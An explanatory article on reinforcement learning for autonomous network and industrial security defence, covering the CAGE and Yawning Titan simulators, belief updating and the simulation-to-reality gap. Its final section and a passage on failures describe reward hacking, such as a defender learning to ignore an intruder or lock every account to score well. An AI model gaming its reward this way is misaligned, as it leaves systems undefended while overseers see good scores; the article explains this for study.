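# Reinforcement Learning and Meta-Learning for Autonomous Security Decisions, and Their Safety Risks

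## How a learned agent makes security decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an *agent*, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. A related technique, meta-learning, trains the agent to adapt quickly when its surroundings change. Since the late 2010s, researchers have applied reinforcement learning to computer security. An agent may defend an office network, keep intruders out of an industrial plant's controllers, or attack a system on its owner's behalf to find weak points.

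The main argument for such agents is that they could respond faster than people. Most security software that uses machine learning detects intrusions and leaves the response to people. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of HermeticWiper, a program that Russia used to wipe Ukrainian computers on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers had analysed it and provided a signature within hours, but a month later it was still disabling computers in Ukraine. An agent that could act on an alert might have prevented some of that damage if it had chosen the right action, which is the difficult part of the task.

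### One turn of the decision loop

Consider a defender agent in a simulated factory network. The network comes from CAGE 2, a public competition that Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) describe in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. It has 13 machines: office computers at the front, servers behind them, and at the back an operational server without which the factory cannot run. An attacker agent already controls one office computer and is trying to reach the operational server. (The literature calls the attacker red and the defender blue.)

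Time advances in steps, and in each step both sides make one move. Say that the attacker has just broken into one of the middle servers with an ordinary user's rights. The defender receives a row of 52 bits, four for each machine, and the four for this server indicate a break-in. They might not have done. In the version of the simulator that McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) used for *SoK*, a review of the field with experiments of its own, one break-in in twenty fails to show up at once. The defender now has to pick one action:

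- It can wait. That costs nothing today, but the attacker's next move may be to take full control of the server, and that move always succeeds.
- It can analyse the server, which reveals how much access the attacker has.
- It can remove the intruder, which works only as long as the attacker lacks full control.
- It can restore the server to a known good state. This works in every case, but it disrupts whatever the server was doing.
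- It can place a decoy, a fake service that slows the attacker down.

If the agent picks removal, the action fails when the attacker takes full control in the same step, because the attacker moves first. The agent then loses a point in every step until it restores the server, and it also loses a point for restoring it. After each step, the agent receives a new row of bits and the loop repeats, for up to 100 steps.

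That one turn illustrates nearly all the subject's basic terms. The *state* is the full truth about the network, including which machines the attacker controls. The *observation* is what the defender receives, here the 52 bits. It usually omits part of the state, which is called partial observability. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to *actions*. The *reward* is the number the simulator returns after each step. In CAGE 2 it is never above zero. The defender loses 0.1 for each office computer the attacker fully controls (except the one it holds from the start), 1 for each server it fully controls, 1 for each restoration, and 10 whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server.

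A full run of the game is an *episode*, and the agent's aim is to collect the highest *return* over it. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give the standard definition:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, each r is the reward of a later step, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces rewards more the later they come. The choice of γ can determine what the agent does. With γ at 0.99, the value that McFadden and colleagues used, a disruption that would lose 10 points 50 steps from now counts as a loss of about 6 points, so it is worth losing 1 point to restore a server and prevent it. With γ at 0.9, the same disruption in the same network counts as a loss of about 0.05 points, and the policy with the highest return doesn't prevent it.

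On working machines, a step is an interval of real time. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested defensive agents on a network of 37 virtual machines. Every 30 seconds, software queried the monitoring system for new alerts and converted those that matched a known attack technique into database entries. The policy read the database and returned one action: switch a machine off, cut it off from other parts of the network, or wait. The two learned policies in the trial waited 85% and 94% of the time.

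### How the policy learns

The policy usually starts as a neural network with random weights, so its choices are no better than chance. Two methods of improving it account for most of the work described here.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a *value-based* method. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where it learned seven video games from the pixels on the screen. The network learns to predict, for each available action, the return that would follow from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. This prediction is the action's value, Q(s, a). The agent then takes the action with the highest value. Learning relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which holds on average for correct values:

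Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the situation that follows. Suppose the network's estimate for restoring a server is −6. The agent tries it and receives a reward of −1, and the network's estimate for the best next action is −3. With a discount factor of 0.99, the right-hand side is −1 + 0.99 × (−3) = −3.97, so training shifts the estimate from −6 towards −3.97. Mnih and colleagues stored past steps in a memory and trained on random samples from it, because consecutive steps are too similar to teach much. They also made the agent act at random, always at first and later in one step out of ten, so that it could discover good actions it had undervalued.

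*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The agent acts for a batch of steps using its current policy. A value function, learned alongside the policy, estimates the return expected in each situation. An action's *advantage*, A, is the return that followed it minus this estimate. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

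The danger is overshooting, since a single lucky batch can wreck a decent policy. PPO guards against this with a limit on how much each update can gain from changing the policy. Write ρ for an action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is a small number such as 0.2. If the policy restored a server with probability 10% and this turned out well, the formula gives credit for raising the probability to 12% and no credit for going further on the same evidence. Schulman and colleagues tried the method with and without the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. With ε at 0.2 the average was 0.82. Without any limit it was −0.39, mostly because training went disastrously on one task.

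PPO is among the most common algorithms for training network defenders. Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, think the hard part is turning a defence problem into states, actions and rewards, and that the algorithms are not the main bottleneck.

### Yawning Titan, CAGE 2 and MiniCAGE

A new policy performs badly for a long time, so no operator would let it train on a live network. Training also needs a steady supply of attacks, and on real equipment it would take too long. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained defenders for a small plant's operational technology (OT), the equipment that runs its industrial processes. Each run took 5 million steps. In a simulator, training converged in about an hour on a laptop processor. On their working replica of the plant, where each step lasts 30 seconds, 5 million steps would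 take nearly five years.

The replica is an *emulator*, meaning that it runs real software. Each component of the plant runs in its own container, an isolated compartment within a computer's operating system. A *simulator* is fast because it only applies rules to a table of machines and their conditions. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simulator therefore cannot reveal the side effects of a real configuration change. Even so, most of the experimental evidence about learned defenders comes from simulators, particularly two families of them.

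Yawning Titan is the simpler. Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*; the British government developed it. A network is a set of points joined by lines. Each point has a vulnerability score between 0 and 1 and a record of whether it is isolated, whether the attacker holds it, and whether the defender knows. The defender can scan, repair, isolate, reconnect or reset machines, reduce their vulnerability and deploy decoys, and the experimenter decides which of these to allow. A formula settles ordinary attacks. An attacker of skill S succeeds against a machine of vulnerability v with a probability, in per cent, of

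100 × S² / (S + 1 − v)

With both numbers at 0.5, one attack in four succeeds. If v rises to 1, it is one in two.

Yawning Titan's developers left out operating systems, passwords and specific software flaws so that anyone could try a new method quickly on ordinary hardware. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of such tools, objects that the actions available to attackers and defenders do not correspond to realistic ones. Both points are fair. Yawning Titan suits questions about learning itself, such as what happens as a network grows. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), for example, uses networks of 10 to 100 machines. But a good score in Yawning Titan is weak evidence that an agent could defend an actual office. The attackers are also simplified. According to the developers' page, *YAWNING TITAN*, the tool trains only defenders,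 against attackers that act by fixed probabilities.

Members of the Technical Cooperation Program, a defence-research partnership, built CAGE 2, which is more detailed. Its network has 13 machines in three subnets, or sections: five office computers in the first, three servers and the defender's own machine in the second, and three operational hosts and the operational server in the third. The defender has 145 actions. Eleven types of action (analysing, removing, restoring and placing eight types of decoy) can each target any of the 13 machines, which gives 143. The other two actions are waiting and scanning the whole network.

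The competition supplies scripted attackers. *B-line* starts with the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. *Meander* starts without the layout and works through each subnet machine by machine, taking full control wherever it can before moving on. A third attacker does nothing, which tests whether defenders respond to intrusions that aren't there. Kiely and colleagues ran sixteen submitted defenders for a thousand episodes in each setting. The entry at the top of their table averaged about −14 against B-line over 100 steps, and between −16 and −17 against Meander. One disruption of the operational server lowers the score by 10.

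An early description of the CAGE software promised both a simulator and an emulator, but the public release contains only the simulator, according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* (2024). In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that the simulator confused one decoy with another, that only some kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty, and that the observations missed attacks on certain machines. The team fixed these bugs and wrote a lightweight version, MiniCAGE, which ran up to about 950 times faster when simulating many networks at once.

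In a test of how faithfully MiniCAGE copies CAGE 2, three scripted defenders played against two scripted attackers in both versions, and the scores agreed almost perfectly. This suggests that the rules match, but it is weaker evidence that learned policies would behave the same in both, because they tend to reach situations that scripts don't. MiniCAGE does differ in merging the eight decoys into a single action that deploys the strongest one. McFadden and colleagues therefore count 53 defender actions in MiniCAGE, compared with 145 in CAGE 2. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) nevertheless describes the actions in the two versions as the same. Choosing among 53 actions is easier to learn than choosing among 145, so scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

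Some environments also include ordinary users, whom the literature calls green. Their activity matters because it adds noise. Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained without these users may learn to stop attacks in ways that also stop people from working.

### What people use it for

McFadden and colleagues collected 66 significant papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply reinforcement learning with neural networks to security. Only seven concern autonomous network defence. Fifteen train agents to craft malicious files or traffic that detectors miss, fifteen cover intrusion detection, and ten look for flaws in software and websites. Six are about penetration testing, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, in which the agent plays the attacker. Microsoft released CyberBattleSim, a toolkit for research on agents in company networks, with *Gamifying machine learning for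 stronger security and AI models* (2021).

Industrial intrusion response is similar to network defence, but it also has physical consequences. In Le and Stadler's study, an attacker tries to tamper with two water tanks in a plant. The defender sees only counts of network traffic and can reset a computer, a tank's control process, or everything. On the emulated plant, their best policy performed nearly as well as one with full knowledge of the attacker's progress. They list the lack of operational safety constraints as a limitation; a reset that interrupts a real process could itself cause harm.

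The same formulation also fits problems outside computing. In patrol planning, an action is the next place to send a guard, and the opponent looks for gaps in the patrols. In air combat, an action is the next manoeuvre against another aircraft.

Nyberg and colleagues' trial is one of the more realistic tests of network defenders, with simulated office workers, an automated attacker and five human operators for comparison. The scores add up the harm done by the attacker and the disruption caused by the defence, so scores nearer zero are better. The attacker was either "guided", taking the fastest path to a payroll machine, or "exploratory", roaming the network.

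| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No action at all | −2,883 | −10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | −9,525 | −12,157 |
| Learned policy | −13,205 | −14,270 |
| Learned policy, trained with false alerts | −5,812 | −8,597 |
| Human operators | −2,956 | −2,875 |

Nyberg and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did better overall than the hand-written rule, but this is true only of the policy trained with false alerts. The other learned policy did worse than the rule against both attackers. The five people tested did far better than any of the software, although that is a small sample. Against the guided attacker, doing nothing worked as well as anything else. This is partly because the scoring heavily penalizes switching machines off, and a different penalty would have changed the ranking.

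All of this work is research. In June 2023 Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use anywhere. Nyberg and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still call their approach far from practical for a real organisation, chiefly because false alerts disrupt it. Le and Stadler plan to move to an industrial testbed next. Defence bodies fund some of this research. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded MiniCAGE, and a programme of the American research agency DARPA supported Le and Stadler. The US Army's agent programmes, by contrast, concern buying agents for service.

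### Small policies and language models

The policies described so far are tiny. McFadden and colleagues' MiniCAGE defender turns 78 input numbers into a choice among 53 actions through two layers of 64 units, with roughly 13,000 adjustable weights in total. It starts with no prior knowledge and learns only from its simulator. Hicks and colleagues regard this as an advantage in security, where attackers exploit the assumptions people make when designing a system.

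A language-model agent is built on a very large network trained on text, so it starts with general knowledge of firewalls, operating systems and attack techniques, and it can write and explain commands. Frydman and colleagues built a defence system from such agents using GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model. One copy of the model suggests a countermeasure, another turns it into commands for real network equipment, and a third criticises the result. The system then repeats the original attack on an emulated network to see whether the countermeasure works. Over 1,782 attempts, 46.7% of the countermeasures hindered the attack and left normal connections intact, compared with 10.7% when a single agent did all the jobs. The attacker followed a script and could not adapt. A person would still have to deploy any countermeasure.

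At present, the two kinds of agent do different work. The small policy chooses from a fixed menu at each step, with almost no computation, while the language model invents new measures but takes longer. This division is becoming less clear. Frydman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which language models, acting as the attacker in a simulated network, equalled or beat agents trained for the task by reinforcement learning. Developers also use reinforcement learning to refine language models after the initial training on text, often with the same algorithms. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, starts from PPO's clipped formula. A language model therefore has a policy and a reward in the sense given above, and can learn bad behaviour from a badly chosen reward just as a small policy can.

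### How these agents fail

A learned agent can fail because its reward was wrong. McFadden and colleagues mention a defender that locks every account on the network, which may score well but helps no one. Gaining reward this way is called reward hacking. An agent can also fail when conditions differ from those in training. Nyberg and colleagues trained their better policy with a false-alert rate of 1%, but the rate was about 3% once office workers were active, and the policy's losses against the guided attacker rose by about 80%. Finally, an adversary can make an agent fail by manipulating it, for example by triggering alerts on healthy machines until the defender shuts those machines down.

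## Describing a security task as a decision problem

To train a defender with reinforcement learning, its designers first have to define the state, what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how long a step lasts and when an episode ends. The training algorithm does not change these definitions, so an agent can master the task as defined and still be useless for the real one.

### When a simpler method will do

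Reinforcement learning is meant for problems in which an action changes what happens next. Restoring a server, for example, removes the intruder and interrupts the server's work. Labelling an email attachment as malicious usually has no effect on the next attachment, so a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples, is enough. If the program must choose among several responses and gets feedback only on the one it chose, a *contextual bandit* is enough. It learns from rewards, as reinforcement learning does, but assumes that its choice has no effect on the next case. McFadden and colleagues recommend bandits for detection tasks with independent samples. A reinforcement learning agent trained on such samples may learn connections between them that come only from the order in which the designers presented them.

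Other tasks are sequential but involve very little choice. Hicks and colleagues cite a formulation in which the defender has two actions, to continue or to stop and intervene, so it only has to learn when to intervene.

Even where the decisions do affect each other, a simple rule should be the baseline, because organisations use rules now. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) points out that many already run playbooks, which are scripts that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears.

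A good rule can be hard to beat. Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, trained defenders directly on an emulated network of eight machines with simulated users. Their rule sets up a decoy login service and a fake file at the start. It then isolates any machine that triggers a decoy or raises an alert about stolen privileges, and reboots it once if no more alerts follow. One attacker, "Avoidant", withdraws at the first sign of a decoy, while the other, "Enticed", carries on if the target looks valuable. Scores nearer zero are better:

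| Defender | Avoidant attacker | Enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No action | −178 | −285 |
| Random actions | −152 | −242 |
| Hand-written rule | −138 | −88 |
| IQN | −118 | −84 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |

IQN and Rainbow are standard algorithms descended from DQN. After three days of training on eight copies of the network, IQN scored 4 points higher than the rule against the Enticed attacker, but its results varied by about 21 points between training runs. FOE-Dreamer, which learns a model of the network and trains inside that model, did much better than the rule against both attackers.

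The rule also has to be sensible. Nyberg and colleagues' rule stopped their attacker, but it acted on every alert and so disrupted the network badly. An agent that beats this rule may still be no better than a rule that waits for a second alert.

### A water plant as a decision problem

The industrial plant that Le and Stadler studied at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm shows what a full description involves. Its three supervisory hosts are an engineering workstation and two computers from which operators watch the process. These hosts run the plant's two water tanks through two controllers. The attacker starts from the office network and wants to reach the tanks.

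The state records how far the attacker has got on each host. A host can be undiscovered, discovered, scanned, exploited (the attacker has access) or inspected (the attacker has learned how to control the tanks from it). The state also records whether each tank's process is normal or corrupted and the attacker's latest action, giving 7,500 possible states in total.

The defender sees none of this and instead receives six counts of packets, the units in which data crosses a network, every 30 seconds. One covers traffic between the plant's subnets, three cover traffic between each host and the office network, and two cover traffic between each controller and the supervisory subnet. The defender then picks one of seven actions: wait, reset one of the three hosts, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the machine and changes its credentials and network address,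 which shuts the attacker out but can interrupt the plant's work.

Every state and action has a cost, and the defender tries to keep the total low:

| Condition or action | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| Host undiscovered or discovered | 0 |
| Host scanned | 0.2 |
| Host exploited | 1.5 |
| Host inspected | 3.5 |
| Tank process corrupted | 10 |
| Reset of one host | 2 |
| Reset of one tank process | 3 |
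| Reset of everything | 12 |

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, consists of these lists of states, observations, actions and costs, together with two sets of probabilities. The transition probability T(s′ | s, d) is the chance that the system moves from state s to state s′ when the defender takes action d. The observation probability Z(o | s′, d) is the chance that the defender observes o after action d leads to state s′. A discount factor, an episode length and a starting state complete the description.

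The word "Markov" means that the next state may depend only on the present state and action. Designers therefore have to include in the state anything from the past that still matters. Suppose an intruder steals a password from a server, and the defender then restores the server without changing the password. If the state records only who controls each machine, the network looks clean even though the intruder can log back in.

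However, the number of possible states grows quickly as the state includes more detail. The state in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) includes the attacker's access to each machine, the services running on it and the services the attacker has seen there. The model has about 10³⁹ states.

If the defender could see the true state, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which is much easier to solve. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) starts from a three-state model and makes its detector imperfect by adding only two numbers, the probability of a false alarm and the probability of a missed attack. Unless both are zero, the defender has to act on the probability of each state, and the best policy becomes far harder to compute than in an MDP.

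### Updating a belief

The defender's *belief* is its probability for each possible state, given everything it has observed and done so far. After each new reading, it updates the belief with a form of Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, d) · Σ T(s′ | s, d) · b(s) / η

Here b is the old belief, b′ is the new one, the sum runs over all states s, and η scales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1. The sum uses the old belief to predict how likely each new state is, and multiplying by Z gives more weight to the states that make the latest reading likely.

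Take an example with invented numbers. A host is either clean or compromised, and its condition doesn't change between readings. The defender starts with a probability of 0.1 that the host is compromised. Traffic spikes in 60% of periods if it is compromised and in 10% if it is clean. After one spike, the probability of compromise is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4

After a second spike it is

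(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8

Suppose the penalty is 2 for a reset and 4 for ignoring a real compromise. After the first spike, the expected penalty for ignoring the spike is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the defender should wait. After the second, it is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the defender should reset the host. A defender that saw only the latest reading could not tell these two situations apart, because the readings are identical.

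The answer depends on the model. If the attacker breaks into a clean host with a probability of 5% between readings, the belief rises from 0.4 to 0.43 before the second spike and to 0.82 after it, close to the original 0.8. But if a spike is only twice as likely on a compromised host (20% against 10%), two spikes raise the probability to just 0.31, and a reset isn't justified. The calculation also treats the spikes as independent evidence. A backup that runs for a minute could cause both, in which case the second spike adds almost no evidence and 0.8 is much too high.

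### What the plant study found

To apply the update to the plant, Le and Stadler needed to know how traffic looks during an attack. They ran their emulated plant for 14 days, divided into 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, while scripts attacked it and other programs imitated office users, an engineer and routine control traffic. They also varied details of each attack, such as the ports and the size of the data sent.

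Even this was far too little for the full model. It has 52,500 combinations of state and defender action, and the researchers assumed that each would need about 2,000 readings. Collecting those roughly 100 million readings at 30 seconds each would take a century. They therefore measured only how traffic varies with the attacker's current action. Under that simplification, an intruder who controls a host and does nothing produces the same traffic as no intruder, so the defender can suspect a quiet intruder only from earlier observations.

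Computing the belief exactly was also too slow, because each update has to consider every pair of states. Le and Stadler therefore used a *particle filter*, which keeps 500 guesses, each a complete state of the plant. At each step, the filter moves every guess forward according to the transition probabilities and then favours the guesses that fit the new packet counts. If 300 of the 500 guesses have the workstation exploited, the belief that it is exploited is 0.6. The policy receives these fractions separately for each host, each tank and the attacker's latest action. This keeps its input small but loses some information, such as whether two hosts are under independent suspicion or exactly one of them is compromised.

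Le and Stadler trained three versions of the defender with PPO. One received the latest packet counts, another the last four sets of counts, and the third the particle filter's belief. They compared these with a defender that could see the true state, and with a rule that resets a component when its expected cost passes a threshold. Of the three attackers, one took the fastest route to a tank, one explored first, and one avoided machines the defender had just reset.

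The agent with the particle filter, mentioned earlier, nearly matched a defender with full visibility. It also learned faster and reached lower costs than both agents fed raw counts, against all three attackers. Its costs were still lower than theirs on the emulated plant, over 20 episodes against each attacker, although it did somewhat worse there than in the simulator. More history gives a policy more to learn from but also more to sort through, and the agent fed four readings tended to do worse than the agent fed one.

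The threshold rule also uses a belief, but it has no learned policy. It weights the probability of each stage of the attack by that stage's cost. The particle-filter agent consistently beat the rule in the simulator, but Le and Stadler report no test of the rule on the emulated plant. The agent may have done better partly because the rule counts only the cost of the current step. An exploited host costs 1.5 and a reset costs 2, so if the threshold equals the reset cost, the rule does not reset a host even when the attacker certainly has access to it. Over two steps the same host costs 3, which a policy that looks ahead can take into account. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) concludes that a security team could display the probability that each host is compromised without using any reinforcement learning.

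Pogorelec also identifies the main weakness in the result, which is that the filter needs a description of the attacker's strategy. It updates its guesses using the transition probabilities, which include that strategy. The agents fed raw counts also trained against these attackers, but they had no such description while running. Part of the particle-filter agent's advantage may therefore come from information about the attacker that a real defender wouldn't have.

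It is unsettled how much an inaccurate model matters. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) states that attackers and defenders generally have wrong models of the infrastructure and of each other. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which uses beliefs to help language models plan, warns that none of its mathematical guarantees hold if the model is wrong. An agent may still work in practice without those guarantees. *Gather or Act?* (2026) studied agents that must decide during an incident whether to collect more evidence or respond, and distorted the beliefs behind their training labels, for instance by shifting the prior odds by a factor of 2.7. Across all decisions, moderate distortions did no measurable harm, but one shift in the prior did significant harm in a set of stress tests. Labels that committed to a single cause were significantly worse than labels made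 with hindsight when decisions were scored by the belief, but the difference was uncertain when decisions were scored with hindsight. On this evidence, roughly correct probabilities are often good enough, and false certainty is the more serious error. The study doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately behaves differently from the model.

### What the agent sees and can do

A simulator can include information in its observations that a real network can't supply. Hicks and colleagues describe such observations as "magic". An obvious example is a field showing whether each host is compromised. A policy that relies on this field will fail without it. Hidden information can still help in training, as long as the policy doesn't need it afterwards. Du and Kiekintveld recorded the attacker's true actions and used them to train part of their agent to predict the attacker's next move from ordinary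 alerts. After training, the agent needs only the alerts.

Simple simulators tend to leave out an ambiguity in those alerts. In Du and Kiekintveld's network, an administrator's routine health check produces the same port scan as an intruder looking for targets, so isolating the machine could stop the administrator instead of an intruder.

An observation can also contain too little information. McFadden and colleagues tested this with Link, an agent that looks for cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another person's browser. Link builds an attack string piece by piece and receives a list of 47 features describing the string so far. Some features combine several items. For example, one indicates an image, video, audio or SVG tag, so the agent can't tell which it has used. They gave the combined items separate features, which brought the total to 53, and trained both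 versions 20 times on a set of websites with 32 known flaws.

The original version found 75.2% of the flaws on average (95% confidence interval 59.4–90.9%), and the version with separate features found 85.3% (76.7–94.0%). McFadden and colleagues call such improvements significant, but the intervals overlap heavily. Judging from their widths, the difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The result fits the argument that merged states hurt learning, but it is weak evidence on its own. The lower end of the interval rose from 59.4% to 76.7%, which suggests that separate features may also make poor training runs less common.

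The format of the observation matters as well as its content. Most designs, including CAGE 2, put the data for all machines into one fixed-length list. Nyberg and colleagues object that this assumes the network never changes. When someone adds a server, the list no longer fits and the agent needs retraining. Adding up the alerts from all machines avoids this problem, but then the agent can't tell which machine each alert came from. Nyberg and colleagues instead stored observations as a database of machines, alerts and the relations between them, and used a policy that reads any number of entries. The policy identifies a machine by its type and connections, not its name, so what it learns about one web server applies to others.

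Choosing which actions to give the agent involves a similar compromise, because a longer list is more likely to include the response an incident requires but takes more training. Hicks and colleagues advise designers to block actions that are impossible in the current state and to make sure the agent can observe the effects of its actions. The plant defender has no way to investigate, so when in doubt it can only wait for more packet counts or reset something. Du and Kiekintveld's defender, by contrast, can increase the detail of a machine's logs, which improves its later observations without disturbing users.

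### Steps, delays and episodes

In the usual formulation, defenders, attackers and users each act once per step, and every action takes effect immediately. In practice, they can act at any time, and reinstalling a server takes much longer than blocking a connection. Le and Stadler list this simplified timing among the main limitations of their plant model.

Designers of a turn-based model must also decide who moves first. In the turn of CAGE 2 described earlier, the defender failed to remove the intruder because the attacker moved first. In Le and Stadler's formal model of CAGE 2, the defender moves first, so the same attempt would succeed. On a real network, the outcome would depend on which command finished first.

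Giving actions realistic durations creates its own problems. In CAGE 4, a later competition with a team of defender agents, restoring a machine takes five steps, removing an intruder takes three and analysing a machine takes two. If an agent issues a command while its previous action is still running, the simulator discards the command without an error message, but the team still loses a point if the command was to restore a machine. The observation, as documented, doesn't show whether an agent is busy.

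Rice and colleagues measured how much this problem can lower a defender's score. Two published defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, avoid it by reading the busy signal from another part of the simulator. With that check switched off, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −287 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −282. For H-MARL Expert, the same actions ran at every step of all 100 episodes with or without the check, so it defended the network equally well. Its entire drop in score came from penalties for commands that never ran.

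Long actions also complicate training. The standard method is to add up the rewards earned during an action, discounting them for the time that passes, and credit them to the decision that started it. KEEP's training program credits these rewards to the agent's next decision and skips the steps in between. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with and without the busy check, using four random starting points. The version without the check was ahead after 100 updates in all four cases and behind at 200, 300 and 400. Switching off the check changes several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered, but it shows that a choice designers often make by accident can have a large effect.

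Episode length limits which consequences an agent can learn to take into account. Episodes lasted about 8 minutes in Du and Kiekintveld's network and 50 minutes in the plant. Nyberg and colleagues chose two hours because their automated attacker needed about that long to reach its goals when nobody resisted. Some real intruders keep access for months or years before doing any damage. Hicks and colleagues warn that short episodes favour quick wins, and that starting each one with a clean network obscures the fact that nobody can reset a real network this way. They ask designers to justify the episode length from the problem, and to consider a formulation with no fixed end if the attacker is patient.

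The discount factor needs the same care, because it applies per step, not per minute. With a factor of 0.99, a future reward loses half its weight after 69 steps. That is about 34 minutes if a step lasts 30 seconds, but less than 6 minutes if it lasts 5 seconds. A designer who copies the factor between projects may unknowingly change how far ahead the agent looks.

### The virtualisation gap and the modelling gap

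An agent that does well in a simulator often does worse on a real network. Hicks and colleagues divide this simulation-to-reality gap into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the artificial network and the real one, including their machines, users and attackers. One example is a simulated attacker who always takes the same route. The *modelling gap* arises when designers turn a network, real or artificial, into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. The missing busy signal in CAGE 4 is an example.

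The distinction is useful because the two gaps have different remedies. More realistic virtual machines would narrow only the first gap. Training on the production network itself would remove the virtualisation gap completely, but the agent would still receive only the observations its designers had chosen.

Moving an agent between simulators can expose both gaps. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) transferred attack agents among four platforms that represent states, observations and actions differently. The agents' win rate fell from 60.5% on their original platform to 45.2% after transfer without retraining. They kept their full performance when moved between closely matched platforms. The platforms also differ in how their networks behave, so these figures don't show how much of the loss came from each gap.

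The plant study supports the view of Hicks and colleagues that formulation matters more than the algorithm, since the same algorithm gave clearly different results with three different inputs. Du and Kiekintveld's results are evidence against it. Their agents had the same observations, actions and rewards, yet FOE-Dreamer's losses were about half of Rainbow's. FOE-Dreamer also used the record of the attacker's actions in training, but a simpler version with neither that record nor the separate treatment of user activity still scored −78 and −58 against the two attackers, compared with Rainbow's −102 and −76. The findings may differ because of the time needed to gather experience. Steps ran quickly in Le and Stadler's simulator, so learning slowly was only a small disadvantage, whereas each of Du and Kiekintveld's steps took five seconds on running machines.

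## Choosing a reward and checking what it encourages

A network defender should keep intruders out without disrupting anyone's work. A simulator cannot directly compute whether the defender has done this, so designers write a *proxy reward*, a formula that the simulator can compute, such as a penalty for each compromised machine and each reset. *Reward misspecification* means that the formula gives more reward for behaviour the designers would consider worse. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent gains proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended goal. An agent can do this without intending to cheat, because training makes any behaviour that earns reward more common.

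### When ignoring an intruder pays

Suppose a defender protects a single host. It loses 2 points for each step the host is compromised and c points each time it restores the host, and it gains 0.1 points for each step it doesn't intervene. A restored host counts as clean for the step in which the defender restores it. If the host is clean, the attacker compromises it by the next step with probability q.

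A defender that never intervenes ends up with a permanently compromised host and averages −2 + 0.1 = −1.9 per step. A defender that restores the host whenever it is compromised has to do so in a fraction q of the steps and waits in the others, so it averages

0.1(1 − q) − qc

Ignoring the intruder earns more when −1.9 is the larger number, which works out as

c > 2/q − 0.1

If the attacker always returns, the threshold is 1.9. A designer who sets c at 2, so that a restoration carries the same penalty as a step of compromise, would train the agent to leave the intruder alone. If the attacker returns half the time, the threshold is 3.9 and the same reward works as intended. So whether a penalty is too high depends on how often the attacker returns, which the designer doesn't control.

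The threshold also depends on whether the host counts as compromised during the step in which the defender restores it. If it does, the threshold drops to 2/q − 2.1. Against an attacker who always returns, the threshold is then below zero, so the agent gets more reward by ignoring the intruder even when restoring itself carries no penalty.

Similarly, the standard CAGE 2 reward penalises one restoration as much as ten steps with a fully compromised office computer. Restoring an office computer therefore improves the total reward only if the computer then stays clean for more than ten steps or the restoration prevents other losses later. Bates and colleagues argue that this steers agents towards restoring servers, although the attacker has to pass through the office computers to reach them. The agents they trained on this reward restored middle servers about 57 times per episode and office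 computers about 16 times.

### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its average return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if the agent could adopt two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

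In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy return and makes the true result worse.

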